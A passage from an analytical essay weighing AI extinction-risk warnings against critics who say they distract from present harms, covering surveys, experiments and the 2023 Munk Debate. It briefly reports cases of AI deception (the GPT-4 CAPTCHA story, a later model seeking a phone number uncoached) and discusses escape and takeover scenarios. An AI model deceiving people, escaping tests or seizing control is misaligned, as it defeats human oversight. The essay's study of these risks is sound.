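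People can hold a company responsible for its product and still fear the product, just as a dog can be dangerous even though its owner is liable when it bites someone. Hinton and Bengio also want rules that bind developers, so they are closer to the critics on responsibility than the term "rogue AI" suggests.

Other ethics researchers named further harms. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. At FAccT, the main conference on fairness in AI, more than 150 researchers and policy specialists signed a statement in June 2023 that mentioned biased algorithms denying people life-saving healthcare.

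A more recent case is the United States' bombing of a primary school at the start of the Iran war, which killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls. A United Nations committee has called the attack a war crime. The military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target, according to a Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, but that AI tools could reduce processes that once took hours or days to seconds.

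The case shows what the critics mean by a present harm, because people died without any system escaping or pursuing goals of its own. The account comes from a newspaper column rather than an investigation, and it doesn't establish whether officers would have caught the mistake if they had worked more slowly.

### Why Hinton's remark angered the critics

In 2017 Meredith Whittaker began organising her colleagues at Google against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She left in 2019 and says that Google forced her out, which the company denies. Google dismissed Gebru the next year after a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, and later forced out Margaret Mitchell.

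On 2 May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton said on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

Taken literally, Hinton's remark is nearly true by definition, because discrimination can ruin or end a person's life, but it is hard to see how it could wipe out humanity. Whittaker heard the remark as a judgement about whose lives count. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said that present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers. She thought Hinton really meant that those harms were not existential to him. She suggested that rich and powerful men feared superintelligence because it might take away their position.

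A patient who dies because she was denied treatment by an algorithm loses as much as anyone can. But a machine that killed everyone would also kill the people Whittaker wants to protect, so concern for them is no reason to rank extinction lower.

The critics were also angry about Hinton's conduct. Whittaker said she had not seen him at the staff's rallies or heard him support colleagues who lost their jobs. Margaret Mitchell was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. She said Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

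Hinton's silence is relevant to the distraction argument, though it is no evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. Whittaker noted that the people who raised concerns earliest were mostly women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that the public paid attention once the "father" of the field spoke. If news coverage of a danger depends on the speaker's status, a famous man's warning can crowd out a better-documented one.

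### *Nature*'s editorial

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors compared the fear of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors argued that stories of an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race to build one. In the editors' view, technology companies then gain investment and face weaker calls for regulation, while a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion of risk.

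The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalled the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the rocket's seals fail. Managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggested a crude upper limit on the risk of one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

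Few sceptics give estimates low enough to meet that standard. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that forecasts of doom do more harm than good. She told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that the people making decisions about AI don't carry most of the risk. In her book *Prophecy*, she writes that the estimates of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, are probably closer to the truth than more alarming ones. In the study she cites, superforecasters and other experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. That is 38,000 times Price's limit and, in a population of eight billion, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

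Véliz would distrust this arithmetic. She thinks the forecasts differ so widely because nobody has a clue. But then nobody can be confident that the risk is below one in ten million either. Price's principle is a good reason to give the extinction risk some attention, but it doesn't determine how much. The editors could accept it and still believe that the risk was getting too much.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind the warnings

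Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the share is too large because of what some influential people in AI believe. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance humans. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, which might contain trillions of people, some of them digital.

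If trillions of future lives depend on avoiding extinction, even a tiny reduction in that risk can seem to outweigh almost any suffering today. Gebru and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors had this reasoning in mind when they called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. Gebru and Torres go further in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They also argue that the people building it use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

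In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, since it covers a loose group of beliefs. The label also describes the warnings poorly. Hinton thinks the danger may be ten years away or less, in which case most of the people at risk are already alive, and someone can worry about them without caring about trillions of digital people. An idea's unpleasant history doesn't make it false, though it is a reason to examine how its supporters use it.

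Gebru and Torres have a better argument about engineering. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they doubt that anyone can build a system safely without first defining what it is for. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, whereas a general intelligence is supposed to do anything. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks. Hinton and Bengio could use the same argument, because people have reason to fear a system that nobody can test properly.

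### The premises, one by one

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument so that they could check each part. On their account, the critics begin by claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, and they advocate self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
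- Political leaders concentrate their legislation on possible future systems.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

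Funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other media) grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had excited investors and frightened researchers at the same time.

Swoboda and colleagues agreed that executives are prominent in discussions of AI policy, but attributed this to the money and power they already had. Tobacco and energy executives have been prominent too, usually while playing risks down. The researchers also found little sign that companies consistently prefer to talk about the future. Unlike hypothetical harms, present ones can embarrass a company. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them unacceptable and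 took the feature offline.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubted that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another. They accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may help people now but do little to prevent extinction. Overall, they judged the claims of distraction "largely unsupported".

One of the paper's seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The paper lists his affiliation, and readers can check its reasoning. But its conclusion depends partly on who should have to prove what, and an author's sympathies could influence that judgment.

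The critics can reply that Swoboda and colleagues demand proof of cause and effect but offer none. Swoboda and colleagues point out that ethics organisations kept their funding and that politicians kept passing laws on present harms, but neither fact shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT brought AI to so many people that concern about its present harms was likely to grow anyway, and that concern might have grown faster with less newspaper coverage of extinction. Given the evidence, it is fair to call the distraction argument "largely unsupported", but that does not mean anyone has refuted it.

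Extinction talk could draw public concern, political attention, money or researchers' time away from present harms, and the evidence differs for each. The best measure of how researchers divide their time is the share of conference papers on each subject.

### Public concern

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether extinction stories make people worry less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

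In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening sentences about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated different risks on measures that included how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

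| Effect of reading the extinction headlines | Scale | First result | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

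People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most of their ratings of immediate harms rose slightly or barely changed, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In June, participants in general also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few large differences will appear by chance. The June experiment was a better test because it had more participants and each rated every risk instead of only one. The difference did not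 reappear there, so the May result was probably due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of reading such stories for years. Participants could also give two dangers nine points each, so the ratings didn't require them to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but they based their published test of distraction on the ratings.

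The control group read no headlines, so the extinction stories did not replace other coverage. On a front page, a story about extinction takes the place of another, perhaps one about an algorithm that denies people healthcare. The critics' fear is partly about that choice, which editors make before readers see the page. Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

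For a long time, extinction was not a popular subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the famous open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to AI, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. A topic that so few people looked up can hardly have crowded out other concerns about AI. The autumn of 2026 may be different, since the Los Angeles Times columnist complained that nearly every news site and cable show had taken up the extinction story, but nobody has repeated the Zurich experiments since then.

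### Political attention and money

The Zurich result is about ordinary people's worries, which are not the critics' main concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

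Early US policy does not fit that pattern well. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content, but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom's decisions as evidence that politicians had not dropped present harms for future ones.

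The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. Swoboda and colleagues find this unsurprising because international meetings concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on lost habitats. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but companies sell the same AI models all over the world, so bias is partly a global problem too.

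By September 2026, American politicians had "fallen over each other" to propose laws reining in AI research, according to the Los Angeles Times column. Some such laws would do little for the people the critics worry about. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, would have let a judge stop a model only over an imminent catastrophe, which would not help someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm. But it is hard to know whether Congress would have passed a law on biased lending if nobody had mentioned extinction.

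Money for work on present harms grew in the months after the warnings. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million to address AI's present harms. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have decided on the August grants before the warnings.

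People who warn of extinction have raised more money. Bengio's LawZero alone has 300 million Canadian dollars, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guesses that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion US dollars over the years, perhaps more. These figures show which cause attracts more money, but not whether either took it from the other. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, or not donated at all. To prove that one cause took money from the other, a critic would need to find funders who moved it between them.

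### People who hold both concerns

The objection fits Bengio poorly, because he had spoken for years about biased data, automated weapons and disruption to jobs. In May 2023 he told the Associated Press that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. His main concern that day was that people would use chatbots to spread disinformation, carry out cyberattacks and try to destabilise democracies.

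Later that month, the one-sentence statement on extinction drew more criticism. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said that such talk distracted the public and regulators from concrete harms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless either to think only of present harms or to ignore them. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* printed both remarks.

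Some people on the ethics side agreed with Hendrycks. Alondra Nelson, who had led President Biden's science policy office, signed the FAccT statement on present harms alongside Gebru. VentureBeat reported that she then cited the view of a policy group she belonged to that present harms and uncertain future dangers both warranted urgent attention.

Agreeing that present harms and extinction risk both matter is easier than deciding how to divide grants and committee time between them. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME, two young researchers, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, tried to ease the conflict by arguing that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction. Chan was a doctoral student at Bengio's institute, Mila.

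Their argument works for some measures. A law that makes developers disclose how they built a model and answer for the damage it does helps both the artist whose work a company took and the person who fears an escaped agent. Price adds that early decisions about a technology can limit later ones, so regulators who learn to control today's systems may be better prepared for more dangerous ones. But other measures serve only one purpose, so spending on them still involves a choice. Removing racist text from training data does not stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment, and a stronger test environment does not help the workers who filter disturbing text.

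The distraction argument also has supporters in business. Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested, said in 2023 that talk of extinction harmed practical efforts to make policy. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, argued that current problems should get full attention. Ethics researchers who make the same argument want much tighter control of companies like Cohere and Meta, so its supporters can have quite different aims.

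### Gary Marcus in September 2026

Marcus (2026) made a new version of the objection two days after Jacob Coxon's warning, in a post titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. Cooper, a CNN presenter, had interviewed Coxon. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believe in the danger. But he argued that a decade of extinction talk had made those companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power was itself highly dangerous.

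Marcus writes that investors put in billions more each time somebody announces the end of humanity. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this claim about hype and investment, and Marcus doesn't supply any in that passage. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports him better, because fear of AI helped to create both companies, which are now racing to develop it. Their founders gave the dangers of advanced AI as a reason to build it themselves, in the hope of doing so more safely than others would.

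Marcus also complains that none of the safety work funded by people who fear extinction has produced a working solution to the central problem. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is consistent with that complaint. The lack of a solution could mean that the work deserves more money or that the money is achieving little, and Marcus leans towards the second explanation. If he is right, there is a good case for spending additional money on present harms even if the extinction risk is large.

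Marcus is calm about 2030 because he has never seen a convincing account of how machines would kill everyone. Researchers at the Rand Corporation, an American policy institute, studied nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means. They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times. Killing everyone is certainly much harder than killing millions, but machines could take permanent control without killing everyone. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will do so soon, but he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, so his reassurance covers only the near term.

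Gary Marcus does worry about AI in general. In October he warned that it would lead to deaths, and said that neither the companies' self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Like Hinton and Bengio, he wants governments to do more.

Talking about extinction may not be the best way to get the public to act on AI risks. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and to children had the most potential to make people act, while extinction came last in every demographic group. The team had no obvious reason to want that result, since it takes the risk of extinction seriously and wants the public to demand rules that would reduce it.

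## The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Bengio debated two of his critics at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter, argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The hall was sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

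Mitchell had argued a similar case in February 2021, when she opposed the textbook author Stuart Russell on a Munk Debates podcast about whether "the quest for true AI" was one of the great existential risks of the time (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

In Toronto, each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, then led about 40 minutes of open discussion before the closing statements. The audience voted by phone at the start and was supposed to vote again at the end, and the side that gained support would win. In the first vote, 67% backed the resolution and 33% opposed it, while 92% said they might change their minds.

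Griffiths used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is not limited to extinction. People could therefore vote for the resolution without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### How the argument went

Tegmark spoke first and returned to an earlier disagreement with LeCun, who had tweeted that engineers could make AI safe by refining it step by step. Tegmark said that the damage a technology could do had grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He argued that refinement might work for weaker technologies but not for superhuman intelligence. In his rebuttal, LeCun said that nobody would suddenly switch on a superhuman machine. Engineers would first build a machine about as clever as a mouse, make sure it behaved properly, and only then build a cleverer one, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording.

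Bengio replied that LeCun's proposals for safe AI were an admission "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed." *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary posted in October 2025, quotes this reply. Bengio had a good point about the resolution, since a threat that engineers must work to prevent is still a threat. But he had not shown that the engineers would fail, which was what he and LeCun really disagreed about.

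The debate then turned to misuse. Tegmark asked LeCun how he would stop someone from giving a murderous goal to a powerful, obedient AI system that anyone could download. LeCun said that good people far outnumbered bad ones and would have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already relied on AI to remove propaganda and hate speech. Mitchell added that terrorists did not need AI to find instructions online for making weapons, and that society's complexity would protect it, because an attack would need a series of very unlikely events to succeed.

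LeCun's example is less comforting than it sounds, because a social network can miss some hateful posts and still work tolerably well, whereas a defence against engineered viruses might have to stop every one. Mitchell took misuse more seriously than the other dangers. Before the debate, she told Griffiths that the "bad actor scenario" was the only plausible one, though she did not believe AI would give bad actors a new way to destroy humanity. The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published his interviews with all four debaters.

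Mitchell also disputed the idea that a machine could be smarter than people in every way yet lack common sense. She argued that a system asked to fix climate change would understand that nobody wanted it to do so by wiping out humanity. LeCun regarded intelligence as generally beneficial. The proponents answered that greater intelligence would only have made Hitler more dangerous.

That answered LeCun well but Mitchell poorly, since she was talking about whether a machine would understand a request. Karl von Wendt discussed the debate that month in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* ("x-risk" means existential risk). One reader thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed a chance to say that a superintelligent system might understand what people wanted and still not care.

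Late in the discussion, the debaters considered how people could lose control to AI even without a malicious user or a disobedient machine. Tegmark had argued in his opening statement that companies run by AI would outcompete those run by people, and that armies with AI generals would defeat those without, so people would hand over one decision after another until they had lost control. The opponents replied that people had adapted to writing and calculators without becoming helpless. The proponents said that workers could move from physical to mental labour when machines became stronger than people, but would have no other kind of work to move to if machines surpassed them at both.

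LeCun's main safeguard does not help in Tegmark's scenario, because owners would have to keep delegating to compete even if every machine obeyed them. Mitchell's doubts about AI's abilities were a better reply. She said companies might not perform better with AI in charge, and without that advantage nobody would have to delegate.

In her closing statement, Mitchell said that exaggerated fears drew attention away from AI's real harms, and she criticised Hinton for playing those harms down. LeCun compared the fears to those about the Y2K bug, the date error that some people expected to cripple computers in the year 2000. Tegmark, who spoke last, told the audience to vote for the resolution if they thought there was any chance of such an outcome.

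### LeCun's disagreement with Mitchell

LeCun and Mitchell, the two opponents, gave incompatible accounts of the future. LeCun expected superhuman AI to arrive and thought engineers would be able to control it, while Mitchell did not think it was near. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Munk AI debate*, understood LeCun to accept that human-level AI might come within 5 to 20 years through research such as LeCun's. He understood Mitchell to think that LeCun's research programme would fail, as would language models.

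At one point the speakers imagined humanity in a boat, with Bengio warning of a waterfall ahead and Mitchell doubting that there was one. LeCun's position amounts to accepting that the danger is real but expecting people to find a way to avoid it.

Either claim, if true, would be a reason to worry less, so their disagreement does not make their side wrong. But each needs to be very likely for the risk to be negligible. Suppose a listener sees a 20% chance that Mitchell is wrong and superhuman AI is near, and a 20% chance that people would lose control of it if it came. The risk of losing control is then 4%. With these illustrative figures, the listener could find both opponents fairly convincing and still have good reason to vote against them.

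LeCun also made a large concession before the debate, when he told Griffiths that language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if developers merely made them larger. He wasn't worried, because he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. That period ends in June 2028, but so far developers have instead turned language models into agents that work for hours on their own. If LeCun was right about language models, companies have spent more than three years building on an unsafe design.

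LeCun's proposed replacement was objective-driven AI. He acknowledged in the same interview that nobody had built it and that he did not know whether it would work, but a few sentences later he said he had a solution and was therefore not worried.

LeCun said that if AI could not be made safe, people would simply not build it. His example was nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers seriously considered in the 1950s but abandoned as too dangerous. Tegmark was less confident that people would show that restraint with AI. He told Griffiths that many thinkers had advised against connecting powerful AI systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that companies under commercial pressure had already done both.

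Von Wendt suspected that the disagreement between Mitchell and LeCun had helped the opponents with the audience. Mitchell dismissed the danger entirely, so LeCun could seem like a moderate who accepted that superhuman AI was possible and had a plan for it. Von Wendt called his own explanation highly speculative, and he openly favoured the other side.

### Why the two sides talked past each other

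Byrnes, who also supported the resolution, thought the debaters often answered different questions. He compared LeCun to someone who says fire is not a serious threat to a city because the fire brigade puts fires out. But the head of the brigade has to treat fire as a very serious threat, or the city will burn. LeCun, Bengio and Tegmark could have agreed about every fact and still voted differently, because LeCun said there was no existential threat since engineers would prevent it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge a threat so that engineers would prevent it.

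The speakers also spent much of their time on when superhuman AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the resolution mentioned neither. Byrnes pointed out that everybody would call a giant meteor an existential threat even if it was due to hit the Earth in 2123. He criticised Bengio for almost conceding that people should worry only if such AI was less than 20 years away. Bengio did not believe that, and had told Griffiths that people needed to start work whether superhuman AI was three years away or 30, since they had done so little about climate change in several decades.

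All four debaters also slipped from asking whether the danger existed to asking what governments should do about it. Byrnes thought the risk very serious but mildly opposed a ban on training large models. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a resolution about slowing research or publishing the most advanced models would have made for a better debate. LeCun and Tegmark disagreed about publication, but the audience could not vote on that question. LeCun wanted open publication, which he compared to the way volunteers write and check Wikipedia, whereas Tegmark feared it would give every would-be killer a superintelligent assistant.

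The debaters disagreed more deeply about evidence. Mitchell said that there was no scientific evidence for an existential threat, only speculation. Tegmark wanted the opponents to provide extraordinary evidence that there was no threat. Byrnes took Mitchell to be asking for a mathematical model that researchers had already tested against data. He replied that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, everybody would take the possibility of extinction seriously despite having no such model.

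Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the debate on the podcast MLST, had more sympathy for Mitchell's complaint. They thought the speakers' arguments were largely speculative and that Tegmark had failed to explain credibly how AI would cause extinction. Byrnes's analogy does not fully address their objection, because his astronomers can see the spaceships, whereas nobody in 2023 had seen a superintelligent machine. Bengio gave a better answer on stage when he said that AI systems had clearly been getting more intelligent, which gave people a reason to prepare even though superintelligence had not arrived.

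Mitchell was right to check some of the proponents' favourite evidence. News reports had claimed that GPT-4 hired a human worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Mitchell found that the model could not hire anyone or use the web. A human tester had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in. Her correction weakened the story, but it applied to a model without the means to act. Three years later, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number without such coaching.

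When Tegmark asked for probabilities, LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell would not give a figure. Tegmark said his side was arguing only that "the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible. A one-in-100-million risk is both negligible and above zero, so someone who agreed with LeCun's estimate could have followed Tegmark's advice and voted for the resolution.

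After the debate, von Wendt's summary first gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio asked him to correct it because the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI. Bengio had obtained it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop on reinforcement learning (training by reward), most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

If the chance of superhuman AI is 30% and the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe is 10%, the correction lowers the estimated risk from 30% to 3%. Bengio's workshop produced only the first figure, by a show of hands, which is a rough method.

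### What the vote shows

The voting system failed during the second vote. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, told ticket holders they would receive a ballot by email within 24 hours, and called the debate a draw for the time being. Von Wendt counted the raised hands of the people sitting behind the stage, a small part of the audience, and found almost a tie.

| Vote | For the resolution | Against |
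|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate, as first shown | 61% | 39% |
| After the debate, final tally | 64% | 36% |

The opponents won by the debate's rule, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to them. The following week, Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a four-point gain. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly four points but becomes three if both percentages are rounded first.

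A swing of three points could easily be chance. Munk Debates has not said how many people voted, but suppose 1,000 did each time, and treat the two votes as independent random samples. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such samples typically varies by chance, is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The swing is about 1.4 times as large. If opinion had not changed at all, chance would produce a gap at least that big roughly one time in six. The six-point fall first shown would have been about 2.8 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce, so the revised count removed most of the statistical evidence for a change.

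The two votes were not independent samples, because many of the same people presumably voted both times. A better test would be to count how many people switched in each direction, but that cannot be worked out from the totals.

Turnout is a more serious problem. People cast their first vote in their seats, but for the second they had to return a ballot sent by email. Even if nobody changed their mind, the result would be 64 to 36 if half of the resolution's supporters replied and 57% of its opponents did. Opponents might well have been keener to reply if they thought their side had done well. More replies would not fix this, since the error comes from who replied.

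The rule also favours the side that starts with less support, because it has more people to win over. If 9% of each side had switched, the proponents would have lost about six points and gained three, which gives the actual result of 64 to 36. The swing is therefore what one would expect if the two sides had been equally persuasive. Munk Debates (2023) was wrong to announce that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, because three points was the net change and many more people could have switched in both directions, as in this example.

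Almost two-thirds of those who replied still supported the resolution after hearing LeCun and Mitchell argue against it. Tegmark had asked for the vote of anyone who thought the risk was above zero, so these supporters did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. The respondents were members of the public who had bought tickets to a debate on AI, so their votes are not direct evidence of what machine-learning researchers believed.

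## What AI researchers believe about extinction risk

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings could have led other researchers in their field to believe in the danger, rank it above other problems, or start working on it. Any one of these can happen without the others. A researcher can believe that AI might end humanity and still find faked videos more urgent, and an engineer with no fear of extinction can spend her career making AI follow instructions because customers want it. Surveys roughly measure belief and priority, while researchers' publications are the best evidence of what they work on.

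### A median of 5%

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of AI since 2016. In October 2023 it contacted everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 to complete a survey that took about 16 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. A very similar survey in summer 2022 drew 738 replies from researchers who had published at two of the same conferences.

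For one question, all respondents had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so at least half the respondents gave it 5% or more each time.

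Respondents also received one of several more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The means below come from the preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| What might cause the catastrophe | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
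| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% | Not asked | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

The answers about losing control are inconsistent with the others. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from it cannot be more likely than one from AI of any kind. Yet in 2023, people asked the narrower question gave answers that were 3.2 percentage points higher on average. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Because the answers changed this much with a few words, they are a rough guide to what people believe.

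Other surveys have produced lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 researchers from two of the same conferences gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey, 36% of researchers who work on language thought it plausible that AI's decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The 5% estimate covers both human extinction and outcomes in which people survive without power over their future, though newspapers often reported it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5% represents literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents described other disasters in their comments. The figure is therefore closer to an estimate of existential risk than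 of extinction.

### After the warnings

The 2022 survey closed in early August, before the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, after the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, the one-sentence statement and the Munk Debate. If the warnings had persuaded large numbers of researchers, the estimates should have risen from the first survey to the second.

The median estimates did not change. On the question that every respondent received, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

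In 2022, researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, they had moved the date to 2047. Hinton and Bengio had become alarmed largely because they came to expect such machines sooner, but researchers on average did not become more worried as their forecast moved earlier.

A small change could have gone undetected. Only 149 people answered the first of the direct questions in 2022, so random variation could mask a real change of three or four points in the mean. The median can also miss small changes because people tend to answer in round numbers. It stayed the same even though the share giving at least 10% fell by ten points.

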